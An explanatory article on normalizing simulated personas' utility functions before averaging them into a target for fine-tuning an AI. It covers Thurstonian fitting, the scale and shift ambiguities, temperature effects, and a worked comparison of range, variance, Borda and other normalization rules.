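# Normalizing simulated personas' utility scales before averaging them into an AI target

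## How do simulated personas' preferences become a target for an AI?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can answer questions as a person described to it. A researcher might tell the model that it is a 52-year-old electrician in Texas, married and Republican, then ask which of two policies it would prefer. The described person is called a persona, and the model that answers for all the personas is called the simulator. Social scientists have tried using simulated personas as cheap substitutes for survey respondents. Some AI researchers also collect the preferences of many personas, combine them into one set, and train a second model to have the combined preferences.

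One way to combine simulated personas' preferences into a target for an AI is to give each persona a utility function, which assigns numbers to states of the world according to how much the persona values them, and then average the functions. This is difficult because the average depends on the units each function uses, and utility has no natural unit, much as temperature can be measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Normalizing the personas' utilities means choosing those units by some rule before averaging.

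### Choices and utilities

The data come from forced choices, in which the simulator reads short descriptions of two outcomes (possible states of the world), labelled Option A and Option B, and must reply with one letter. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the Center for AI Safety, used outcomes as varied as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth. The study put each question to a model 20 times, ten with the options in one order and ten in the other. The swap matters because a model with no real preference often favours one letter. In such cases, GPT-4o leaned towards "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet towards "B". The result for each pair is the share of answers each outcome received, such as 80% for one and 20% for the other.

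A utility function gives every outcome a number, with preferred outcomes getting higher numbers. Such a function exists when preferences are complete (every pair of outcomes can be compared) and transitive (preferring A to B and B to C means preferring A to C). Actual answers meet these conditions only roughly, so Mazeika and colleagues fitted the numbers with a Thurstonian model, which treats each outcome's utility as a normally distributed random quantity and predicts that the outcome with the higher draw is chosen. The fitted utilities predicted 92.0% of GPT-4o's answers to pairs left out of the fit, compared with 50.3% for a program that answered at random. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, did the same with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, and got 94.4% on average. A single set of utilities therefore summarizes a model's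 forced choices quite well, at least when the model answers as itself and not as a persona.

### The simulated citizen assembly

Mazeika and colleagues wanted to change these numbers as well as measure them, because they disliked some of what they found. By their estimate, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and most of the models they tested had similar political preferences. They propose utility control, which means training a model until its choices match a chosen set of utilities. To decide whose utilities to use, they drew on citizen assemblies, in which members of the public, picked by lot to be representative, deliberate on a contentious issue.

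The researchers simulated their own assembly. They drew citizen profiles from the US Census Bureau's 2023 American Community Survey, with age, gender, ethnicity, occupation, household income, marital status and state of residence. They then randomly assigned each profile a party, Democrat or Republican, with equal probability. Every question went to six citizens, all played by Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Each citizen cast one vote, and each outcome's share of the six votes became the target for that question. Although this was called an assembly, the citizens did not deliberate. They cast 76,476 votes in total, on 12,746 questions covering 373 outcomes.

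The model they retrained was a smaller one, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They fine-tuned it, which means that they continued the training of an already finished model, and pushed its probability of answering "A" towards the assembly's vote share for A. If p is that share, and P(A) and P(B) are the model's probabilities for the two letters, the training minimizes

−p log P(A) − (1 − p) log P(B)

averaged over the questions. For any one question the expression is smallest when P(A) equals p. A second term penalized changes in the model's internal activations on ordinary text, so that it would not lose its other abilities. Training used 10,196 of the questions and left 2,550 for the test. Before training, the model sided with the assembly's majority on 73.2% of the test questions, and afterwards on 90.6%.

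That is a large gain, but the test questions compare outcomes from the same list of 373 as the training questions. The figure therefore measures how well the model fills in missing comparisons, and is weaker evidence about unfamiliar subjects. Mazeika and colleagues do see some wider effect, since the retrained model also moved away from the cluster of other models on their political map.

It is less clear whether utilities guide anything besides forced choices. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the model named its own highest-utility option 36.6% of the time before the retraining and 30.0% after it. Zhou and Ackerman tested whether utilities affect effort by telling models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition. They varied whether the model ranked that outcome high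 or low. Blind judges preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance, whereas work done after a plain exhortation to do well won 76.8% of its comparisons. The test covered utilities the models already had, and nobody seems to have repeated it with utilities instilled by fine-tuning.

Simulated citizens can also misrepresent the public. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) used six current models to simulate 640 census-grounded Korean personas and compared their answers with national surveys. The personas' answers differed from the public's by 23 to 31 percentage points on average and were far too uniform. On one question about work and family, every persona played by GPT-6-sol took the same side, while 61% of real respondents did. Such errors pass into the target however one combines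 the answers. Mazeika and colleagues describe their assembly as a proof of concept.

### Pooling votes or averaging utilities

The assembly study pooled citizens' votes rather than fitting a utility function to each citizen and averaging the functions. Its data would hardly have allowed the latter, because each question went to a separate draw of six citizens and no citizen answered a long series of questions. Elsewhere in the study, Mazeika and colleagues did fit utilities to simulated politicians and included party averages, but only to place them on the political map beside the models.

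Averaging utilities is appealing because votes discard intensity, meaning how strongly someone prefers one outcome to another. A four-to-two vote looks the same whether the two losers were almost indifferent or dreaded the result. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example. Suppose 70% of a population prefer some option to the status quo by one unit of utility, and the other 30% prefer the status quo by ten. The option's mean utility is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3, so it should lose if the average decides. But if everyone votes, with a standard amount of randomness in their choices, people with a one-unit preference pick their favourite about 73% of the time and people with a ten-unit preference almost always do, so the option wins with about 51% of the vote. It would still win if the minority preferred the status quo by a thousand units, because each person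 has only one vote.

The example is also relevant to chatbots, which companies commonly train by reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, a reward model learns from many people's choices between pairs of answers and then scores the chatbot's output. Aouad and colleagues show that, under a simplifying assumption about the data, a reward model fitted to pooled choices recovers a weighted average of people's utilities that gives the least weight to people with the most decisive preferences.

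Another argument, which the economist John Harsanyi made in 1955, starts from first principles. If society's preferences obey the usual axioms for rational choice among gambles, and society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is, then its preferences must take the form of a weighted sum of individual utilities. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) relies on this theorem to consider only such sums. Aouad and colleagues also rely on it, adding the condition that society treats everyone alike, but they note that the theorem is about gambles while their utilities are for definite outcomes. The same mismatch exists for any utilities fitted only to forced choices between definite outcomes.

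### Fitting each persona and taking the mean

The alternative to pooling has two stages. First, every persona compares outcomes from the same outcome list, and the researcher fits a separate utility function to each persona's answers. Second, the researcher averages the functions outcome by outcome. For n personas with utilities u₁ to uₙ, the mean utility of an outcome o is

ū(o) = [u₁(o) + u₂(o) + … + uₙ(o)] / n

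and the resulting function ū is the mean-utility target.

A model can be trained on such a target mostly with existing methods. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) describes the step for a single person's preferences. For each pair of options, the researchers computed the difference in utility implied by the chosen preferences and converted it into the odds with which the model should pick one option over the other. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to bring its actual odds closer to those. When the target was nearly risk-neutral, with a key parameter of 0.0001, the trained model's choices implied a value of 0.000087. This is close enough to suggest that a model can learn numerical utilities, not only vote shares.

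The idea of averaging simulated people's preferences is older than today's language models. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) imagined a future AI that would learn a model of every living human, ask each modelled human to rate possible futures from 0 to 1, and act to maximize the average rating. He conceded that "no rigorous basis exists for simply adding numerical utility values", but did so anyway because he thought the alternative was an AI with one person's values, which would make that person a dictator.

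A limited search of preprints found no work from 2025 or 2026 that fine-tuned a language model on the mean of utility functions fitted to separate personas. The closest is an experiment by Aouad and colleagues, who took 200 personas from a larger set of "digital twins", each built from a real American's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini simulated the personas and gave each one's probability of preferring one chatbot reply to another, for 43,834 pairs. The researchers used these probabilities to fit a vector of utilities to each persona. They then averaged the 200 vectors without rescaling them and treated the mean as the population's true preferences. Next, they tested how closely a reward model could approach that mean from a pooled sample of the personas' choices. The standard method's result was 63 degrees from the mean's direction and disagreed with it on about 12% of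 pairs. Their own method reduced this to 41 degrees and 8%. They used the mean to evaluate reward models and did not train a language model to adopt it.

The number of answers needed may be one reason the approach is rare. A list of 500 outcomes contains 124,750 possible pairs. Mazeika and colleagues reduce this to 8,965 by choosing pairs as they go, favouring those whose utilities look close and whose outcomes have had few comparisons so far. At 20 answers per pair, one persona needs 179,300 answers, more than twice the number of votes in the entire simulated assembly. Two hundred personas would need almost 36 million. Each answer is only a single letter, however, and fewer are needed when the simulator's probabilities are available. Aouad and colleagues read the probability of each option directly instead of sampling repeatedly. Reading each pair once in both orders would reduce the count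 to 17,930 per persona.

A problem remains that no amount of computing removes. Take two personas, a nurse in Ohio and an electrician in Texas, and two outcomes, a new high-speed railway and a cut in income tax. Suppose that the fits give these utilities:

| | Railway | Tax cut |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 3 | 0 |
| Electrician | 0 | 2 |
| Mean | 1.5 | 1 |

The railway has the higher mean. If we double the electrician's numbers, along with the randomness that the fit attributes to the electrician's answers, the model of the electrician still picks the tax cut over the railway with the same probability as before, so the doubled numbers fit the answers equally well. But the tax cut's mean is now (0 + 4) / 2 = 2, while the railway's is still 1.5, so a model trained on the average would learn to prefer the tax cut.

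## What does a Thurstonian fit leave undetermined?

Doubling the electrician's utilities changed which outcome had the higher mean but left every predicted choice alone. The formula behind the fit explains why. In a Thurstonian model, where the outcome with the higher random draw wins, each outcome x has a mean utility μx and a standard deviation σx, which measures how much the persona's valuation of x varies from one answer to the next. Mazeika and colleagues assume that the draws for two outcomes x and y are independent, so their difference follows a normal distribution with mean μx − μy and variance σx² + σy². The probability that x comes out ahead is therefore

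P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) that lies below z. The formula gives Φ(0), or 50%, when the two means are equal, and Φ(1), or about 84%, when the gap between them equals the noise in the denominator.

### Shifts, scales and the average

Now replace every mean μ by aμ + b and every standard deviation σ by aσ, where a is a positive number. The fraction inside Φ becomes

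[(aμx + b) − (aμy + b)] / √(a²σx² + a²σy²)

= a(μx − μy) / [a√(σx² + σy²)]

= (μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)

The two b's cancel in the numerator, and a cancels from the top and bottom. The fraction is unchanged, so every predicted probability is too, and collecting more answers could not distinguish the two sets of utilities. Mazeika and colleagues fit 1,000 numbers to each model's choices, a mean and a variance for each of 500 outcomes, but the choices can determine at most 998 of them.

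The shift b turns out to be harmless. Suppose that persona i has its own scale aᵢ and its own shift bᵢ. The average utility of an outcome o is then

ū(o) = [a₁u₁(o) + … + aₙuₙ(o)] / n + (b₁ + … + bₙ) / n

The second term is the same for every outcome, so it raises or lowers every score equally and cannot change the ranking. An absolute zero point therefore wouldn't help, because it would fix b but not a. *AI Wellbeing*, a 2026 study by Ren and colleagues, adds such a zero point to separate experiences that are good for a model from those that are bad, and *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) describes the result as a signed scale.

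The scales do matter, because they work as weights. The difference between two outcomes' averages is

ū(x) − ū(y) = [a₁(u₁(x) − u₁(y)) + … + aₙ(uₙ(x) − uₙ(y))] / n

so a persona with a scale of 10 counts as much as ten personas with the same preferences and a scale of 1. If every persona prefers x to y, then every term is positive and x wins whatever the scales are. But if even one persona prefers x and another prefers y, some choice of scales makes x win and another makes y win. For 200 personas there are 199 free ratios between scales, and on any contested pair of outcomes the separate fits do not determine the answer.

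The unit matters only when someone adds utilities from different sources, and much of the work with fitted utilities uses one model's utilities at a time. The exchange rate between American and Japanese lives is calculated from the numbers of each that one model values equally, and those numbers stay the same if all of that model's utilities double. Zhou and Ackerman likewise took their high- and low-ranked outcomes from the upper and lower thirds of each model's own ranking.

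### How software picks the unit

Whoever writes a fitting program has to choose a unit for the utilities. One convention is to set the noise to 1. This works in Case V, the simplest version of the model that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed in 1927, because every outcome has the same variance. But "the noise" can mean the noise in one outcome's utility or in the difference between two. *Moment estimation in paired comparison models with a growing number of subjects* (2025) gives the noise in the difference a standard deviation of 1. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), which borrows the set-up of Mazeika and colleagues, gives each outcome's own noise a standard deviation of 1, so the noise in a difference has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. A utility gap of 0.50 in the first version becomes 0.71 in the second. This discrepancy is harmless if all the personas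 are fitted with the same program.

The other convention fixes the spread of the means. The program subtracts the average of a persona's fitted means from each mean and divides the result by their standard deviation, so the persona's utilities over the outcome list have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The online tutorial *extracting utility functions from llms*, which re-implements the method of Mazeika and colleagues, does this at every step of the fit. It also divides the noise variances by the square of that standard deviation, so the predicted probabilities don't change.

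Indirect evidence suggests that Mazeika and colleagues standardized the fitted means, though their description of the fit gives only the formula and the number of parameters, not a rule for the unit. They give the scale of their real utilities as −3 to 3, which is about where standardized values fall. For each outcome, they also compute the standard deviation of utilities across models with similar capabilities, which would mean little unless the models shared a unit. The tutorial also supports this, but it is a re-implementation and so only weak evidence about the original program. Anyone with the output can check by computing the standard deviation of the fitted means for each of a few personas. If it is always 1, the program has standardized them.

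If the released program does standardize, averaging its default output already applies variance normalization. The researcher might call the result an average of raw utilities, but every persona's utilities would have the same variance, including those of personas that were nearly indifferent between all the options.

### With the noise fixed, consistency becomes scale

Suppose instead that the program fixes the standard deviation of the noise in a utility difference at 1. Then P(x over y) = Φ(μx − μy), and applying the inverse of Φ to the choice share gives the utility gap. The table lists these gaps alongside those from the closely related Bradley–Terry model, which assumes logistic noise and gives a gap of log[P/(1 − P)].

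| Share of answers choosing x | Gap with normal noise | Gap with logistic noise |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| 69% | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 93% | 1.48 | 2.59 |
| 99% | 2.33 | 4.60 |
| 99.9% | 3.09 | 6.91 |

If the nurse picks the railway over the tax cut 93% of the time, and the electrician picks the tax cut 69% of the time, the nurse's gap (1.48) is about three times the electrician's (0.50). The railway wins the average by (1.48 − 0.50) / 2 = 0.49. But we have observed only that the nurse answers more consistently. If the program had standardized the means over just these two outcomes, both gaps would have been the same size and the average would have been a tie. Whether steadier answers deserve more weight is partly a moral question, and the fit doesn't help answer it.

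Some researchers use this quantity to measure consistency. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) fits a Case V model to a language model's choices among 500 people, places, objects and ideas, then computes its "decisiveness", the average of |2P − 1| over all pairs. A 69% preference contributes 0.38 and a 93% preference 0.86. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* uses a similar score to measure how coherent a model's preferences are. Decisiveness depends only on the predicted probabilities, so it is the same whether the fit fixes the noise or standardizes the means. But standardizing moves the information about decisiveness from the means into the noise, so averaging the means discards it.

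Consistency here means both repeating the same answer when asked twice and giving answers to different questions that fit a single scale. *extracting utility functions from llms* asked Llama 3.2 each question only once, so every recorded probability was 0 or 1. The fit still included a lot of noise because the 15,912 answers did not fit a single scale, and the fitted utilities predicted only 71% of held-out choices. A persona could therefore get small utilities under a fixed-noise convention because it weighs different considerations in different comparisons, even if it feels strongly about each one.

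The utility gaps in the table also depend on the assumed shape of the noise. With normal noise, the gap for a 99.9% preference is 6.2 times as large as the gap for a 69% preference. With logistic noise, it is 8.6 times as large. *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (2025) treats the two models as members of one family that differ only in the curve linking gaps to probabilities. As Mazeika and colleagues note, coherent preferences alone determine utilities only up to monotonic transformations, meaning any change that keeps the order. Assuming a particular curve leaves only a shift and a scale undetermined.

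### Temperature changes the scale too

Sampling temperature is a setting that controls how random a language model's output is. Before the simulator replies, it computes a score for each letter, called a logit. Write ℓA and ℓB for the two scores. At temperature T, the probability of replying "A" is

P(A) = exp(ℓA/T) / [exp(ℓA/T) + exp(ℓB/T)]

and P(B) has the same denominator, so dividing one by the other and taking logarithms gives

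log[P(A)/P(B)] = (ℓA − ℓB) / T

With the noise fixed, a logistic fit sets the utility gap equal to the left-hand side. Every gap is therefore proportional to 1/T. Halving the temperature doubles all of the persona's utilities, although the description of the persona is the same and so are the logits. A 69% preference at temperature 1 becomes 83% at 0.5 and 96% at 0.25. (This is exact only if the answer does not depend on which option comes first.)

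If all the personas answer at the same temperature, 1/T is a common factor, so a logistic fit ranks the averages the same way at any temperature. With normal noise this is only roughly true. In the nurse and electrician example, the nurse's gap is 2.98 times the electrician's at temperature 1 but 2.63 times at 0.5, because lowering the temperature stretches large gaps proportionally less than small ones. Mixing temperatures, or simulators with different response tendencies, would distort the averages more.

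Using the same temperature T for every persona does not remove the ambiguity. Choices depend on the logit gap divided by T, so a description that doubled one persona's logit gaps would have the same effect as halving T for that persona alone, and no one could tell from the answers which had happened.

The effect of temperature is less clear in practice than in the algebra. In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Helzner (2026) varied the sampling temperature and estimated how strongly language models' choices followed expected utility. He tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on sorting insurance claims and on betting on urns with partly unknown contents. The data supported an effect of temperature in two of the four model-task combinations and were inconclusive in the other two.

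### Personas that always give the same answer

Even with the noise fixed, the fit has no finite best utility gap between two outcomes if a persona always prefers the same one. Suppose it picks x over y in all 20 answers. If the gap between their utilities is g, the probability of those answers is Φ(g)²⁰, which is 63% for a gap of 2, 97% for a gap of 3 and 99.9% for a gap of 4, and keeps rising as the gap grows. The same problem occurs across a whole outcome list if every answer agrees with one ranking, since multiplying all the utilities by a larger number always improves the fit. Helzner describes the equivalent problem for logistic noise and solves it with a prior, an assumption about plausible values that the analyst makes before seeing the data.

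Other programs adjust the data. The documentation of a ranking library hosted by SWI-Prolog, a programming system, says that it applies a continuity correction to the win probabilities before converting them to utilities. A common correction adds half a win to each side, which turns 20 wins out of 20 into 20.5 out of 21, or 97.6%, for a gap of 1.98. The gap then depends on how often someone asked the question:

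| Unanimous answers | Corrected share | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95.5% | 1.69 |
| 20 | 97.6% | 1.98 |
| 100 | 99.5% | 2.58 |
| 1,000 | 99.95% | 3.29 |

Clipping, which caps the shares at some maximum, is just as arbitrary. A cap of 99% limits the gap to 2.33, and a cap of 99.9% limits it to 3.09. Regularization penalizes large utilities, and the size of the penalty determines how large they get. The analyst therefore sets a unanimous persona's scale by choosing the cap or the penalty.

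Standardizing the means keeps the scale finite, because the noise can shrink towards zero instead, but it does not determine the spacing between the means. If a persona always ranks three outcomes in the same order, its answers give only that ranking. Means of 0, 0.5 and 1 fit perfectly once the noise is small enough, and so do means of 0, 0.9 and 1.

Real fits come close enough to this for it to matter. In Mazeika and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o gave its preferred answer 90.3% of the time on average, and the largest models had preference cycles (x over y, y over z, z over x) in fewer than 1% of sampled triples. The models were answering as themselves, but a capable simulator might well make its personas equally consistent.

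### Why correlations do not detect a change of scale

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether their settings affected the utilities. When they refitted GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini at several temperatures, the Pearson correlations between the resulting means were above 0.99. They found that the number of samples mattered more than the temperature, particularly for GPT-4o. This makes sense because a share based on 20 answers can only move in steps of five percentage points. In their tests, a program that answered at random had an average confidence of 58.7%, almost exactly the expected share of the more frequent side in 20 coin tosses.

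The high correlations are good evidence that temperature barely disturbs the relative positions of outcomes. They are no evidence about scale. For two lists of utilities u and v with averages ū and v̄, the Pearson correlation is

r = Σ(u − ū)(v − v̄) / √[Σ(u − ū)² × Σ(v − v̄)²]

If v = au + b with a > 0, the numerator and denominator of r both equal aΣ(u − ū)², so r is exactly 1. For example, utilities of −1, 0 and 1 correlate perfectly with utilities of −10, 0 and 10. Lowering the temperature could therefore have multiplied every utility by ten without changing the result of the check.

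The same goes for their tests with different languages, spellings, question wordings and option labels, which also rely on correlations, and for their comparison of simulated politicians. The utilities of a simulated Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with those of a simulated Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and at 0.13 with those of a simulated Donald Trump. The simulator therefore gives different people different priorities, but the 0.98 would be the same if one of that pair cared ten times as much about everything as the other. Held-out accuracy wouldn't reveal the difference either, because it depends only on which of two outcomes has the higher utility.

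A test for scale would compare the standard deviations of the fitted means with the noise held fixed, or the fitted noise with the means standardized. One of Mazeika and colleagues' checks measured changes in utility units. They inserted increasing amounts of software-engineering text before the questions and tracked seven outcomes over ten steps. GPT-4o-mini's utilities drifted with slopes between −0.06 and 0.07. But if the program standardized the means at each step, the overall spread of the means could not have changed.

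Besides the unit, the fit leaves undetermined what each persona is comparing. Mazeika and colleagues point out that an outcome such as "cancer has been cured" is an observation measured against an unstated background. A model that already believes cancer has been cured may give the observation a low utility, so utilities from different models are not perfectly comparable, though the researchers report little distortion in practice. Personas could have the same problem if the simulator imagined different starting points for, say, a wealthy surgeon and an unemployed welder, and no choice of unit would correct it.

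### The same problem in choice modelling

Economists and marketing researchers face the same confounded scales when they fit similar models to people's choices, for example between a bus and a train with different fares and travel times. Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere warned in 1993 that the estimated strength of a taste in such a model is always multiplied by a scale factor, which is larger when the choices contain less noise. If one survey's coefficients are twice as large as another's, its respondents may care twice as much about everything, or their choices may contain half the noise. Swait and Louviere proposed estimating the ratio of the two scales first and then testing whether the tastes agree. In 2012, Stephane Hess and John Rose argued that researchers cannot separate differences in scale from differences in taste among individuals within one survey, even with models designed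 to do it.

The usual remedy, according to Stanford's *Human Preference Models*, is to standardize the variance before comparing datasets. This gives the datasets a common unit by assumption. That is sensible for comparing relative tastes, such as how many minutes of travel a dollar is worth, because the unit cancels. It is less obviously sensible for averaging utilities, because the unit then determines how much each person counts.

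The same confusion arises in chatbot training. Direct preference optimization trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, sometimes with a margin by which the preferred answer should win. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) lets the noise differ between prompts and shows that the margin's meaning then depends on whether it is measured in reward units or noise units. Let Δ be the reward gap, m the margin and q the noise. The log-odds that the preferred answer clears the margin are (Δ − m)/q if the margin is in reward units and Δ/q − m if it is in noise units. If Δ is 2, m is 1 and q is 1, both equal 1. If q rises to 2, the first falls to 0.5, a probability of 62%, and the second falls to 0, a probability of 50%.

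### Utilities from lotteries

Another well-known way to put numbers on preferences uses choices among gambles instead of choice noise. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that if someone's preferences among gambles obey certain axioms, we can assign utilities to outcomes so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. To find these utilities, we can set the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1. If the person is indifferent between getting a middle outcome for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of the best outcome and a 40% chance of the worst, the middle outcome has a utility of 0.6.

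A Thurstonian fit can give a different number for the same person. Suppose they pick the best outcome over the middle one 69% of the time, and the middle one over the worst 93% of the time. With normal noise, the utility gaps are 0.50 and 1.48, which puts the middle outcome about 75% of the way from worst to best. The person can be consistent and still produce both numbers, because the earlier one depends on their attitude to risk and the Thurstonian one depends on the noise in their answers.

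Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the spacing of language models' Thurstonian utilities matches what von Neumann and Morgenstern's method would give. They added lotteries such as "50% chance of $100, 50% chance of $0" to the options, fitted a utility to each lottery from the model's choices, and compared it with the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. The mean error fell as models became more capable, with a correlation of −87.4% between error and score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. On their chart, the error falls from about 1.0 for the weakest models to about 0.3 for the strongest. They found a similar trend when the model had to work out the probabilities itself, as with an upcoming election. So the two methods roughly agree for strong models, although an error of 0.3 is not negligible on a scale from −3 to 3. The models answered as themselves, and simulated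 citizens might do worse.

Smaller models can fail to choose sensibly between gambles. *extracting utility functions from llms* had Llama 3.2 choose between lotteries and solved for the value of each outcome. By these values, losing $10 was worse than permanent deletion. In one answer, the model said it chose an option because that option prioritized saving a human life, but the option was a chance to save a human $50.

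More lottery questions may help less than the theory suggests. Helzner found that adding choices with known probabilities makes utilities recoverable in principle, but in his simulations, with the total number of choices held fixed, it narrowed the uncertainty about them by less than 1%.

Even perfect agreement with the lottery test would not give different personas a common unit. If a lottery's utility equals the expected utility of its outcomes, the two remain equal when we multiply every utility by ten and add five. So von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities also have a free shift and scale. Helzner shows that stretching them has the same effect on predicted choices as making the person more sensitive to differences in utility. He fixes the unit by convention, setting the worst consequence to 0 and the best to 1.

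## Which outcomes win under each normalization?

Helzner sets a person's worst outcome to 0 and best to 1. This is harmless when only one person's utilities are involved, but when a researcher averages several personas' utilities, this normalization and others can favour different outcomes.

### The rules

Most of the rules share one form. The researcher divides each persona's utilities by a scale s, calculated from that persona's own utilities, and averages the results. For n personas, the score of outcome x is

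score(x) = [u₁(x)/s₁ + u₂(x)/s₂ + … + uₙ(x)/sₙ] / n

and the rules differ only in how they calculate s. In the table, m is the number of outcomes, and max, min, mean and median refer to one persona's utilities over the outcome list.

| Rule | Scale s |
|---|---|
| Raw mean | 1 |
| Range | max − min |
| Variance | √[Σ(u(x) − mean)² / m], the standard deviation |
| Max–mean | max − mean |
| Mean–min | mean − min |
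| Mean difference | average distance between u(x) and u(y), over all pairs of outcomes |
| Median deviation | average distance between u(x) and the median |

Range normalization usually also subtracts the minimum, giving [u(x) − min] / (max − min), which runs from 0 to 1, but only the division affects the ranking.

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, define all of these except the raw mean. They mainly discuss a person who is unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory scores actions in its own arbitrary unit, so combining theories raises the same problem as combining people. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Stuart Armstrong, who worked on the problem with them, interprets the difference in max–mean as how much an agent could expect to gain by acting perfectly instead of at random.

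Engineers routinely use some of these rules. *DARC* (2026) standardizes scores from several reward models by their mean and standard deviation before combining them. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), which trains a model to rank lists of items against several objectives, rescales each objective by its minimum and maximum but combines them with a geometric mean instead of a sum. Human ratings need similar care. According to *PEBS* (2026), some raters stretch a 0–100 scale, some compress it and some start from a different baseline, so pooling their raw scores mixes their use of the scale with their opinions.

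Theorists of voting and fair division usually assume that each person's utilities for all the items sum to 1, as Aziz (2019) notes in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*. If the worst item gets 0, this is mean–min normalization in different units, because the sum is the mean times the number of items.

Borda scores ignore the size of the utilities and use only their order. An outcome earns one point from a persona for every outcome the persona ranks below it and half a point for every outcome it ties with:

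Borda(x) = number ranked below x + ½ × number tied with x

The points are then added across personas.

### One example, worked through

Suppose three personas compare five outcomes, A to E. P1 clearly prefers A but also likes B and C somewhat. P2 cares only about C. P3 likes B and D equally and is indifferent among the rest. The table gives their raw utilities. We can use sums instead of means, since dividing every total by three doesn't change the ranking.

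| Raw | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| P2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| P3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum | **3.0** | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0 |

A wins easily, although only P1 likes it at all. For range normalization, we divide only P1's utilities by 3, because the other two personas' utilities already run from 0 to 1.

| Range | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
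| P1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| P2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| P3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum | 1.0 | **1.3** | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0 |

Now B wins. Variance normalization requires each persona's standard deviation:

| | Mean | Squared distances from the mean, A to E | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0.9 | 4.41, 0, 0.09, 0.81, 0.81 | 1.224 | 1.106 |
| P2 | 0.2 | 0.04, 0.04, 0.64, 0.04, 0.04 | 0.160 | 0.400 |
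| P3 | 0.4 | 0.16, 0.36, 0.16, 0.36, 0.16 | 0.240 | 0.490 |

Dividing each persona's utilities by its standard deviation gives

| Variance | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 2.71 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| P2 | 0 | 0 | 2.50 | 0 | 0 |
| P3 | 0 | 2.04 | 0 | 2.04 | 0 |
| Sum | 2.71 | 2.85 | **3.04** | 2.04 | 0 |

and C wins. (These are population standard deviations, which divide by the number of outcomes, five. Dividing by four instead would shrink all the sums by the same proportion.) C would also win a "raw" average if the fitting program had already standardized the means.

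The Borda scores put B back in front:

| Borda | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| P2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| P3 | 1 | 3.5 | 1 | 3.5 | 1 |
| Sum | 6.5 | **8** | 7 | 5.5 | 3 |

The remaining rules split between B and C:

| Rule | Scales for P1, P2, P3 | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max–mean | 2.1, 0.8, 0.6 | 1.43 | **2.10** | 1.54 | 1.67 | 0 |
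| Mean–min | 0.9, 0.2, 0.4 | 3.33 | 3.50 | **5.67** | 2.50 | 0 |
| Mean difference | 1.38, 0.4, 0.6 | 2.17 | 2.32 | **2.93** | 1.67 | 0 |
| Median deviation | 0.78, 0.2, 0.4 | 3.85 | 3.65 | **5.77** | 2.50 | 0 |

The Borda result is also relevant to pooled votes, like those in the simulated assembly of Mazeika and colleagues. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain why a single Bradley–Terry utility function fitted to everyone's pairwise choices ranks outcomes by their Borda scores. At the best fit, each outcome's average predicted chance of winning equals its actual share of wins against a randomly drawn rival, and that share is proportional to its Borda score. The result assumes that every pair's true vote share is known and that each outcome's fitted utility can take any value. Under those conditions, pooling the choices of P1, P2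 and P3 would also put B first. Halpern and colleagues say that Borda favours broad acceptability over strong support, which fits B's position as second for P1 and joint first for P3.

### Why the winner changes

It helps to write w₁, w₂ and w₃ for the weights that a rule gives the three personas, meaning 1 divided by each scale. From the raw utilities,

A beats B if 2.1w₁ > w₃

A beats C if 2.4w₁ > w₂

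C beats B if w₂ > 0.3w₁ + w₃

No weights can make D or E the sole winner, because every persona likes B at least as much as either of them.

With raw utilities, all three weights are 1, and A wins because P1's numbers are the largest. If the fitting program had expressed P1's utilities in a unit three times as large, they would have been (1, 0.3, 0.2, 0, 0), and B would have won the raw average.

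Range normalization gives each persona the same distance between its worst and best outcomes. P1's weight falls to 1/3, which is too little for A to beat B. P2 and P3 now have equal weights, so P2's support for C and P3's support for B cancel out, and P1's slight preference for B over C makes B the winner.

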